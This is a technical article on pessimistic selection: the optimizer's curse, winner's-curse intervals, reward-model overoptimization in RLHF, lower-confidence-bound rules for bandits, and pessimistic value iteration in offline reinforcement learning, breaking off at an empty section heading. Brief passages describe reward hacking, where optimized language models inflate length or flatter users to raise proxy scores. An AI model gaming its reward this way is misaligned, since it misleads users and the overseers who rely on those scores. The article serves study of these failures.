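# Pessimistic rewards: using lower confidence bounds to correct for selection on noisy estimates

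## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

In statistics and machine learning, pessimism is a rule for choosing among options whose true values can only be estimated. A greedy chooser picks the option with the highest estimate. A pessimistic chooser first subtracts a margin from each estimate to account for its uncertainty, which gives a lower confidence bound, and then picks the option with the highest bound. Researchers now apply this rule when training language models, where a learned score stands in for human judgement.

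Whoever picks the largest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too large, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered a decision maker who pays for a study that values several alternatives and then chooses the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that each estimate was unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the study. The decision maker should still expect the chosen alternative to fall short of its estimate.

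### The arithmetic of a maximum

The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. Suppose ten options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest is too low only when all ten are, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The highest estimate exceeds 1 about 82% of the time, because a single estimate is below 1 with probability 0.841, and all ten are with probability 0.841¹⁰, or 0.18. On average, the highest estimate is 1.54, while the true value of the chosen option is 0.

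With more options the average climbs, ever more slowly (log is the natural logarithm here and below):

| Number of options, k | Average highest estimate | √(2 log k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

No exact formula gives the middle column for every k, so people compute it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online comparison of the methods, notes that the same list of values works for all normal noise once each value is multiplied by the standard deviation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-looking of 100 equal options will look about 12.5 points better than it is, on average.

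The right-hand column is an upper bound with a short proof, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out. Write M for the highest of k normal estimates with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and take any positive number t. The exponential function curves upward, so exp(t × the average of M) is at most the average of exp(tM); this is Jensen's inequality. Since M is one of the k estimates, exp(tM) is at most the sum of exp(tX) over all of them, and each term in that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

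average of M ≤ (log k)/t + tσ²/2.

The bound is tightest at t = √(2 log k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log k). Nothing in the argument requires independent estimates.

The formula is a poor approximation. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) recommend against using it unless the number of draws is enormous. They suggest using the point that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 0.56/k instead. For 500 options, this gives 3.06, while the true average of the highest draw is 3.04. The formula does get the growth right. The bias has no upper limit, but going from 100 options to 10,000 adds only 1.34 standard deviations.

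The effect is weaker when the options share errors. Two plans for developing one oil field, for instance, share any mistake about how much oil is there. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints an example from Smith and Winkler with two equally good alternatives, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high in 75% of cases. If the errors always coincide, this falls to 50% and the average bias disappears.

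### An overstated value and a wrong choice

The general result needs neither equal true values nor normal noise. In Ben-Haim's proof, let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

estimate of w − value of w ≥ estimate of w − value of b ≥ estimate of b − value of b.

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one because w has the highest estimate. The noise does not affect which option is b, so the last expression averages zero. Therefore the first expression, which is how much w's estimate overstates its value, averages zero or more.

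Besides expecting too much, the chooser may have picked the wrong option. Regret measures this second harm as the true value of the best option, b, minus the true value of the winner, w. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates the two harms by showing that the winner's estimate minus its own true value equals the winner's estimate minus the true value of b, plus the regret.

Suppose two options have true values 1 and 0, and their estimates have standard normal noise. The better option has the higher estimate 76% of the time, so choosing the highest estimate gives an average regret of 0.24. The chosen option's estimate is on average 0.44 above its own true value and 0.20 above the true value of the best option. The average overestimate is 0.92 when the worse option is chosen and 0.29 when the better one is. Even the better option's estimate is too high on average when it is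 chosen, because it is more likely to be chosen when its error is positive. These correct choices contribute half of the total overstatement.

The two harms, overstatement and regret, also respond differently to the gaps between options. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced their original figures, which were wrong because of a simulation error. With Δ = 0, the overstatement is at its largest, 0.85, but there is no regret because all the options are equally good. With Δ = 1, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and overstates its value by 0.54 on average (the original paper had 0.22). With Δ = 2, the chooser finds the best option 92% of the time, and the average overstatement falls to 0.21.

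A correction can fix the winner's inflated estimate without improving the choice of winner. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant, which is wrong about every option but ranks them all correctly. Similarly, subtracting the same constant from every estimate can remove the bias in the winner's estimate but cannot change which option wins. Only a correction that differs between options can do that. Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two equally noisy treatments. They recommend the uncorrected estimates for low regret, but cross-fitting (choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another) predicted the winner's performance better unless the treatments were far apart.

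### Confidence intervals for a winner

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, constructed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. For standard normal noise, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96. The 95% rate holds for an option chosen before seeing the data. If 100 options are all worth 0 and we choose the one with the highest estimate, its interval contains the true value only when that estimate is below 1.96, which happens in 8% of repetitions.

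Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe the usual correction, which is to widen the intervals until they all contain their true values at once with 95% probability, so that the winner's interval is covered whichever option wins. The simplest method uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. With 100 options, each interval may fail with probability 0.05% instead of 5%, and its half-length grows from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors. This is wider than necessary when one option is far above the rest, so Zrnic and Fithian's own method shortens the winner's interval when few other options come close.

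### From lists of options to reward models

In machine learning, the choice is seldom among just ten options. The learner chooses a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, this is the probability of each response to a prompt. Often the learner has only offline data, a fixed dataset it cannot add to by trying things out, and must use it to estimate how well a great many policies would do. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) relates the resulting optimism to overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of its training sample. Similarly, the decision that scores best on a sample does so partly because of the accidents of that sample.

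Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Developers have the model write several responses to a prompt and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a score, which is a proxy for its quality. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. In the simplest variant, best-of-n sampling, the developer leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the ten-option problem with n options.

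In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score, which represented true quality, then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

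Gao and colleagues plotted the curves against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α reflects the gain from early optimization and β the rate at which that gain erodes. The best-of-n curve therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

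Other groups have since found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while the model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. That is a small sample, but on 320 held-out questions the finished model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong.

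In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the most true improvement preference data can support is roughly proportional to √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. This result comes from the same calculation as the bound on the highest of k draws, and it closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. When data are the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum improvement by a factor of only about 1.4.

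The basic optimizer's curse explains the gap between the proxy and gold curves, but not why the gold curve falls. Gao and colleagues analyzed the case where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold score, or half a point if the variances are equal. This fraction is always positive, so harder selection would always raise the gold score on average. A falling gold score therefore means that the errors have some other form.

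Unequal noise alone can make true quality fall as the search grows. Suppose that true quality is standard normal for all responses, and that the reward model scores 99% of them exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 10 on the remaining 1%. The best-scoring of 10 responses will usually be one that was scored exactly, with a true quality around 1.5. Among 10,000 responses, about 100 will be scored with large errors, and the highest of those will score around 25 but have an average true quality of 0.25, so the longer search typically selects a worse response. Errors do not always have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which an imperfect proxy can also bring steady improvement, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on how its errors relate to what the search selects for.

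### Statistical and systematic error

Statistical error is error from limited data, and it would average out over repeated samples of the same kind. Suppose people are indifferent between two styles of answer, and a reward model is trained on ten comparisons between them. About 34% of the time, one style or the other will win seven or more, and the model will learn a preference that does not exist. With 1,000 comparisons, the observed share would almost always be within three or four percentage points of one half.

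Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove systematic error. If labellers tend to favour the longer of two answers regardless of quality, a reward model will learn to reward length, and another million comparisons from the same labellers will only make it learn that preference more precisely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists inflated length and flattering agreement with the user among the behaviours that make proxy reward diverge from true reward. A confidence interval whose width is computed from the amount of data will narrow as the data grow, even if this kind of error remains.

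Gao and colleagues' experiments contain statistical error, since each proxy learned from a limited set of comparisons. They probably also contain systematic error, because a model with 3 million parameters can hardly reproduce every judgement of one with 6 billion. They have no error from biased labellers, because they treat the gold model's verdict as the truth.

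## How the lower-confidence-bound rule works

*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) illustrates the problem with two restaurants. One has an average rating of 5.0 from 5 reviews, and the other has 4.8 from 1,000. A greedy rule picks the first, although five reviews are weak evidence. The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule compares the lowest plausible value of each true average and picks the second.

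In general there are k options, a setting that theorists call a multi-armed bandit. Option i has an unknown true value μᵢ. The data contain nᵢ noisy observations of it, with average mᵢ, and the chooser cannot collect more. The rule is to choose the option with the largest value of

mᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ = √(2 log(k/δ)/nᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the width, and δ is the probability of error that the chooser will accept, such as 0.05. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule in this form. This form assumes that the noise in a single observation has a standard deviation of 1 and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the standard deviation is σ, the width is σ times as large. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the width.

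The same formula works for bounded observations, because noise confined to a range of length R is no worse for this purpose than normal noise with standard deviation R/2. Ratings from 1 to 5 stars have a range of 4, so σ is 2 in the formula. With δ = 0.05, the widths for the two restaurants are 2.43 and 0.17, so their lower bounds are 2.57 and 4.63.

### Where the width comes from

For a single option, the probability that the average of n observations exceeds the true value by more than t is at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ/k and solving for t gives the width.

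All k bounds must hold at once, as with confidence intervals for a winner, so the rule uses δ/k instead of δ. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, then by the union bound the probability that at least one fails is at most δ, even if the options' errors are correlated.

The width grows slowly as k increases or δ decreases, because both appear inside a logarithm. With 21 options and δ = 0.05, the width is 3.48 standard errors (a standard error is 1/√nᵢ here). It rises to 5.80 with a million options and the same δ, and to 4.61 with 21 options and a δ one hundred times smaller. The formula is somewhat too cautious for noise that is exactly normal, where 2.82 standard errors would be enough to make all 21 lower bounds hold with 95% probability.

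Sometimes the union bound can cover fewer quantities than there are options. Cief and colleagues choose ranked lists of items, such as search results, and there are about 10³⁰ ways to list ten items out of 1,000. In one of their models, a user reads from the top and clicks on the first item that appeals to them. The value of a list is the probability of a click, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − θ) over its items, where θ is the probability that an item appeals. Replacing each θ with its lower bound gives a lower bound on the list's value. If the item bounds hold for all 1,000 items, the list bounds hold for every list.

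### Why regret is at most twice one width

Suppose that every average is within its width of the true value. With normal noise this has probability at least 1 − δ, because the normal tail is at most half of exp(−nt²/2), which leaves room for errors in both directions. Let a be the truly best option and s the one that the rule selects. Then

μₐ − μₛ
≤ μₐ − (mₛ − bₛ)
≤ μₐ − (mₐ − bₐ)
= (μₐ − mₐ) + bₐ
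≤ 2bₐ.

The first inequality holds because the selected option is worth at least its lower bound. The second holds because s has the highest lower bound. The equality only rearranges the terms, and the last inequality holds because a's average is at most bₐ below its true value. Xiao and colleagues include this proof in a footnote and believe it was already folklore.

After the first line, the proof compares s with a only through their lower bounds, and any other option i would do as well as a. Write gapᵢ for μₐ − μᵢ, the amount by which option i falls short of the best. The same steps give a regret of at most gapᵢ + 2bᵢ, and since this is true for every i,

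regret ≤ the minimum over i of (gapᵢ + 2bᵢ).

This stronger form follows from a theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020). It is useful when the best option is poorly measured but another is well measured and nearly as good. For example, if the second-best option is worse by 0.1 and has a width of 0.05, regret is at most 0.2, however little is known about the best one.

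Neither bound depends on the widths of bad options, so a chooser can know almost nothing about a thousand of them and still have a good guarantee, as long as one good option has plenty of data. Bad options affect the guarantee only through their number, which enters each width as log k.

Greedy choice has no such protection. Buckman and colleagues prove a bound for a chooser who maximizes any score in place of the true value:

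regret ≤ min over i of (gapᵢ + the underestimate of i) + max over j of (the overestimate of j).

The first term is small if the data contain at least one good option that the score does not underestimate by much. The second term is small only if the score does not overestimate any option by much. If the score is the plain average, the bound becomes min(gapᵢ + bᵢ) + max bⱼ, so the guarantee depends on the least-measured option. Subtracting each option's width from its average keeps the score from overestimating any option, which removes the second term, but the underestimate in the first term can then be as large as 2bᵢ instead of bᵢ.

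A chooser can also subtract only a fraction α of each width, which gives

regret ≤ min over i of (gapᵢ + (1 + α)bᵢ) + (1 − α) × max bⱼ.

Setting α = 0 gives the greedy choice, and α = 1 gives the full LCB rule. Buckman and colleagues note that the best value generally lies between the two.

These guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Xiao and colleagues also bound average regret when all true values lie between 0 and 1. They add δ to the bound because the intervals fail with probability at most δ, and regret is at most 1 when they do.

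### An example with 21 options

Suppose one option has a true value of 0.5 and 400 observations, and twenty others each have a true value of 0 and 4 observations. Each observation has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 0.05.

The average for the good option has a standard error of 0.05, so it will nearly always be between 0.4 and 0.6. The averages for the worthless options have a standard error of 0.5, and the highest of the twenty is 0.93 on average. Greedy choice takes a worthless option about 96% of the time.

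The width is 3.48/20 = 0.17 for the good option and 3.48/2 = 1.74 for the others. A worthless option is therefore chosen only if its average exceeds the good option's by 1.56, which means an average of about 2.06, more than four standard errors above its true value. With twenty such options, one of them is chosen about once in 2,500 repetitions.

The LCB rule performs better than its guarantee, but the guarantee is still informative. The rule's regret bound is 2 × 0.17 ≈ 0.35. Regret here can only be 0 or 0.5, so this bound implies that the rule finds the good option at least 95% of the time. The corresponding bound for greedy choice is 0.17 + 1.74 = 1.91, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 0.5.

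Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme example with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first gives 1 with probability 0.99, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The others give 1 with probability 0.01, and the data contain one trial of each. The first action's average is almost certain to be below 1, while at least one of the other 999 will almost certainly have an average of 1 from its only trial. Greedy choice therefore almost never selects the first action. With δ = 0.05, the width for a single trial is 2.23, so even an action that gave 1 on its only trial has a negative lower bound.

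They argue that this is less contrived than it looks. When decisions come in sequence, the options are whole policies. There are far more policies than data points, most of the policies are bad, and the data often come from a few similar policies, as when experts provide demonstrations.

### When the best option has little data

If one of the twenty rarely tried options instead had a true value of 1.0, it would be the best option, but its lower bound would average 1.0 − 1.74 = −0.74, compared with 0.33 for the well-measured option. The LCB rule would miss the best option about 98% of the time and choose the option worth 0.5 instead. With 27 observations of the best option rather than 4, the rule would choose it about half the time.

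The table compares greedy choice, the full LCB rule, and a rule that subtracts half of each width.

| Amount subtracted | Best option worth 0.5: how often the rule misses it | Average regret | Best option worth 1.0: how often the rule finds it | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy) | 96% | 0.48 | 56% | 0.44 |
| Half the width | 10% | 0.05 | 28% | 0.40 |
| The full width (LCB) | 0.04% | 0.0002 | 2% | 0.49 |

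In the second case, the full LCB rule does slightly worse on average than greedy choice. Its regret is almost always 0.5, while the regret of greedy choice is usually either 0 or 1. Subtracting half the width does best here, but that depends on the numbers in the example. A chooser who does not know the true values cannot tell which case applies.

This failure is consistent with the theory. Twice the width of the best option is now 3.48, so the simpler bound is useless. The stronger form uses the well-measured option and gives 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. The rule is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best option among those with enough data, and a better option with hardly any data does not improve that guarantee.

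How much this matters depends on who collected the data. Cief and colleagues point out that companies have usually already tuned their recommendation systems to show good items, so those items have many observations and narrow widths. This favours the LCB rule, but if earlier users or developers overlooked the best option, the rule will tend to overlook it too. Xiao and colleagues simulated both situations with 100 options. The LCB rule beat greedy choice when the data contained many trials of the best or tenth-best option. When there were few trials of the best options, an optimistic rule, which adds the width instead of subtracting it, did better than both.

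Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, express the same dependence through a coverage coefficient C. If a bandit dataset has N observations and a fraction 1/C of them is expected to come from the best option, regret under the LCB rule is at most of order √(C/N), ignoring logarithms. Since N/C is the expected number of observations of the best option, this is the two-width bound in different notation.

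Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that the LCB rule can need more data than necessary when the data come from someone who already chooses well. If more than half of the data is expected to come from the best option (C below 2), and one picks the most frequently tried option, the probability of error falls exponentially with N. For example, if each of 100 observations has an 80% chance of being of the best option, that option fails to have a majority less than once in a billion repetitions. This method ignores the observed rewards, so it is only as good as the judgement of whoever collected the data. They also prove that the LCB rule cannot be optimal both in this range and outside it unless the person using it knows which one applies.

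### When all the widths are equal

The LCB rule ranks option i above option j when mᵢ − mⱼ is greater than bᵢ − bⱼ. If every option has the same number of observations, the widths are equal and the rule selects the same option as greedy choice for any δ.

The reported value of the chosen option does change. In the earlier example of ten worthless options, the highest estimate averaged 1.54. With δ = 0.05 the width is 3.26, so the highest lower bound averages −1.72. The chooser picks the same option as before but now reports a value that is too low, because a lower bound is a cautious figure and not an unbiased estimate of the option's value.

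When every estimate has the same width b, subtracting a fraction α of that width does not improve the regret bound either. Buckman and colleagues' formula gives (1 + α)b + (1 − α)b, which is 2b for every α. They call this kind of correction "blind pessimism".

Pessimism can therefore improve a choice only when the options differ in uncertainty by enough to reverse the order of their estimates. In the earlier example, the reward model scores 99% of responses exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 10 on the remaining 1%, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses had an average true quality of 0.25. If the developer knew which responses were in the unreliable 1%, the LCB rule would subtract about 49 points from each of their scores and nothing from the others. It would then select the best of the exactly scored responses, which has an average true quality of about 3.85. If the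 developer knew only the overall error rate and subtracted the same margin from every score, the selected response would still have an average quality of 0.25.

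## What pessimism guarantees in offline reinforcement learning

The rules described so far apply to a single choice. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state, or situation. A doctor who adjusts a drug dose over successive visits faces this kind of problem. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must find a good policy from records of earlier episodes.

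### Values over several steps

Theorists model the problem as a Markov decision process with episodes of H steps. At step h, the policy takes an action a in a state x. The environment then returns a reward between 0 and 1 and draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on h, x and a. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode.

Let Q_h(x, a) be the average reward from step h to the end if the policy takes a in x and then continues as usual. Let V_h(x) be the average of Q_h(x, a) over the actions that the policy might take in x. Then

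Q_h(x, a) = average of [reward + V_{h+1}(next state)],

with V_{H+1} = 0 because nothing follows the last step. The right-hand side is the Bellman backup of V_{h+1}. For the optimal policy, V_h(x) is simply the highest Q_h(x, a). Anyone who knew the environment could therefore find the optimal policy by working backwards from the last step, a method called value iteration.

An offline learner has to estimate each backup, for example by averaging the reward plus the estimated next value over all recorded visits to state x that were followed by action a. Taking the maximum of these estimates causes the optimizer's curse at every step, and the backups carry the inflated values from later steps into earlier ones.

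Suppose the first action leads to room L or room R and gives no reward. Room L has one action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the data contain 400 trials of it. Room R has ten actions that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the data contain four trials of each. The highest of the ten sample averages in room R has an expected value of 0.86, so room R usually looks better than room L. Greedy value iteration chooses room R about 97% of the time, and each time it loses 0.2 in expected reward.

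### Where the regret comes from

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the regret of such a policy into three parts. Write π* for the optimal policy, π̂ for the learned one, and Q̂ and V̂ for the learner's estimates. Let ι_h(x, a) be the true backup of V̂_{h+1} minus Q̂_h(x, a). This is the error that the learner adds at step h, taking the later estimates as given, and it is positive when Q̂ is too low. Then

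regret = − Σ E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[Q̂_h(x, π*) − Q̂_h(x, π̂)].

The sums run over the H steps, E_π averages over the states and actions that occur under π, and Q̂_h(x, π) is the average estimate for the action that π takes in x. Jin and colleagues call the three terms spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error.

The split comes from writing regret as (V* − V̂) + (V̂ − V^π̂), with all values taken at the starting state. The second bracket is how much the learner overestimates its own policy. It is the sum of the overestimates along that policy's path, which gives the first term. The first bracket is the sum of the underestimates along the optimal path, plus a correction wherever the two policies act differently.

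The optimization error is never positive if π̂ always takes the action with the highest estimate. The spurious correlation is an instance of the optimizer's curse. It would average zero if someone had fixed π̂ before seeing the data and each estimate were unbiased. But the learner computes π̂ from the same estimates, so π̂ tends to reach states and actions whose estimates are too high. The optimal policy depends only on the environment, so the estimates along its path are not selected for being too high.

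In the earlier example with 21 options, greedy choice had an average regret of 0.48. This is the sum of a spurious correlation of 0.92, an intrinsic uncertainty that averages zero, and an optimization error of −0.44. Spurious correlation is harder to control in problems with many steps, because a dataset seldom contains enough visits to every state and action.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose starts from V̂_{H+1} = 0 and repeats four operations for h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

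1. Estimate the backup of V̂_{h+1} for every state and action.
2. Subtract a width Γ_h(x, a).
3. Raise any result below 0 to 0, and lower any result above H − h + 1 to that number, since the remaining steps cannot pay less or more.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as V̂_h(x).

In the example with two rooms, only the 11 average payments need estimating. For rewards between 0 and 1, the width √(log(2 × 11/0.05)/(2n)) covers errors in both directions for all 11 at once with 95% probability. The width is 0.09 in room L and 0.87 in room R. An action in room R that paid in all four trials has a lower bound of 0.13, and the other actions there have a lower bound of 0. Room L has a lower bound of about 0.61, so the algorithm goes there.

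Jin and colleagues call Γ a valid uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimated backup of V̂_{h+1} is within Γ_h(x, a) of the true backup, for all steps, states and actions at once. This is harder to achieve than in a bandit because V̂_{h+1} also comes from the data, so a bound that holds for one fixed function is not enough. The learner can either use a larger width that holds for every function the algorithm might produce or use separate data for each step. Rashidinejad and colleagues use separate data in their version of the algorithm.

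Suppose now that Γ is valid and that the estimates are indeed within their widths. As in the one-step proof, subtracting Γ leaves a result that is at most the true backup and at least the true backup minus 2Γ. The cut-offs in operation 3 do no harm, because the true backup lies in the same range. So 0 ≤ ι_h(x, a) ≤ 2Γ_h(x, a) everywhere. The spurious correlation is then at most zero, as is the optimization error, and only the intrinsic uncertainty is left:

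regret ≤ 2 × Σ E_π*[Γ_h(x, a)].

In the example, the optimal path goes through room L only, so the bound is 2 × 0.087, or about 0.17. Going to room R would fall short of the optimum by 0.2, which exceeds the bound, so the guarantee alone implies that the algorithm picks room L with probability at least 95%.

The bound does not include the widths of confidence intervals off the optimal path. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, since the guarantee is the same as if the learner had known in advance which path mattered. The learned policy can therefore outperform whoever produced the data. A clinic may give poor treatments most of the time, but the learner can still find the best ones if the clinic has given them often enough.

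The argument asks little of the data. The recorded rewards and next states must come from the environment in which the policy will act, but whoever collected them may have chosen actions in any way, including by adapting to earlier results. Nor does the proof use the fact that π* is optimal. Write gap(π) for the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best one. Then, just as in the bandit case,

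regret ≤ the minimum over π of (gap(π) + 2 × Σ E_π[Γ_h(x, a)]).

### Sharing data between states

Counting visits works only if states recur, and two users seldom send a language model exactly the same prompt. Jin and colleagues therefore also analyse problems where each state and action has a known list of d features, φ(x, a), and where expected rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. Every backup is then linear in φ too. The learner estimates it by regressing the recorded reward plus V̂_{h+1}(next state) on the features, with a small penalty λ on large coefficients. The width is

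Γ_h(x, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ), where Λ_h = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the records of step h.

The matrix Λ_h measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the data contain 99 records with φ = (1, 0) and 3 with φ = (0, 1). Then Λ_h has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and the square root √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) is 0.1 for the first kind of action and 0.5 for the second. For an action with φ = (0.6, 0.8), which does not appear in the data, it is √(0.36/100 + 0.64/4) ≈ 0.40. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the square root becomes 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times that pair appears in the data.

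Jin and colleagues prove that Γ is valid if λ = 1 and β is a large enough constant times dH√(log(2dHK/ξ)), where K is the number of recorded episodes. If the data also cover the optimal policy, meaning that Λ_h grows in proportion to K in the directions this policy uses, then regret is of order d^{3/2}H²/√K, ignoring logarithms. This is the product of dH from β, an average square root of order √(d/K) at each step, and the number of steps, H. Keeping this bound the same requires 8 times as many episodes if the number of features doubles, and 16 times as many if the number of steps doubles.

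β is this large partly because the proof must cover every V̂_{h+1} the algorithm might produce. Using separate data for each step would reduce β by a factor of √d but leave only K/H episodes per step. Jin and colleagues conclude that splitting the data is worthwhile when H is smaller than d.

They also prove that for any algorithm, there is some linear problem and dataset on which its average regret, divided by the sum of the square roots along the optimal path, is at least a fixed constant. Pessimistic value iteration matches this lower bound up to the factor β. The bound is a worst-case standard, so a rule can meet it without being the best one for a particular problem.

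### How much the data must cover

The concentrability coefficient C^π describes how well a dataset represents a policy π. It is the largest value of d^π(x, a)/μ(x, a), where d^π(x, a) is the share of time π spends taking action a in state x, and μ(x, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. Single-policy coverage means C^π is finite for one policy, usually the optimal one. Uniform coverage means one finite number bounds C^π for all policies. The coverage coefficient in the bandit results above is C^π for the policy that always picks the best option.

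Suppose there are two equally common states and three actions, and the data have these shares:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| State 2 | 0.05 | 0.449 | 0.001 |

If action 1 is best in both states, the ratios for the optimal policy are 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/0.05 = 10, so its coefficient is 10. A policy that takes action 3 in state 2 has a coefficient of 500. This is the worst case over all policies, so the uniform coefficient is also 500. If nobody had ever taken action 3 in state 2, the uniform coefficient would be infinite, but the optimal policy's would still be 10.

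The single-policy coverage coefficient can still be large when there are many steps. Suppose that only one sequence of ten actions reaches a certain state, and that the policy that collected the data gets each action right half the time. That policy reaches the state in one episode out of 1,024, so an optimal policy that always goes there has a coefficient of at least 1,024.

The guarantees that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for the LCB rule depend on the number of states. With one state, as in the bandits above, picking the most frequent option can work better when most of the data come from the best one. With two or more states and one action per episode, a problem known as a contextual bandit, the position reverses. Write C for the optimal policy's coefficient, S for the number of states and N for the number of observations. Regret under the LCB rule is then of order

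√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N,

and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, whatever C is. The learner does not need to know C. If an expert produced all the data, C is 1 and regret falls as S/N, which is as fast as copying the expert.

The term S/N comes from states in which the best action never appears in the data. With a single state, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as N grows, but with several states it shrinks only as 1/N in the worst case. Picking the most frequent action in each state also fails badly when there are several states. If C = 1.2, the wrong action can be the most frequent one in up to 20% of states, even with more data of the same kind. The LCB rule therefore has the better guarantee in this setting, even when most of the data come from an expert.

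For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues let the process run forever but discount a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so that roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Regret for their version of pessimistic value iteration is at most of order √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)). Their lower bound has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵, so with γ = 0.9 the algorithm might need 100 times as much data as the best possible method. The bounds also differ when C is only slightly above 1, because the lower bound depends on C − 1 and the upper bound on C. They conjectured in 2021 that the algorithm is optimal there as well, and confirmed it for a small example with three steps.

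*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) closed the first gap for episodes of fixed length by using narrower widths. A standard width is set as if the reward plus the next value could vary over the whole range from 0 to H. Yin and Wang instead use the estimated standard deviation of that sum after each action, plus a smaller term of order H/n for n visits. With K episodes, this reduces regret from order √(H⁵SC/K) to √(H³SC/K), which is the best possible in the worst case. If actions have fully predictable results, the standard deviations are zero and regret falls as 1/K instead of 1/√K.

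Their bound also replaces the single number C with an average over the optimal path. In the table above, C is 10 because of state 2 alone, although the ratio in state 1 is only 2. The average uses each state's own ratio, so a thinly covered state weakens the guarantee less when the optimal policy seldom visits it.

### Bounding whole policies

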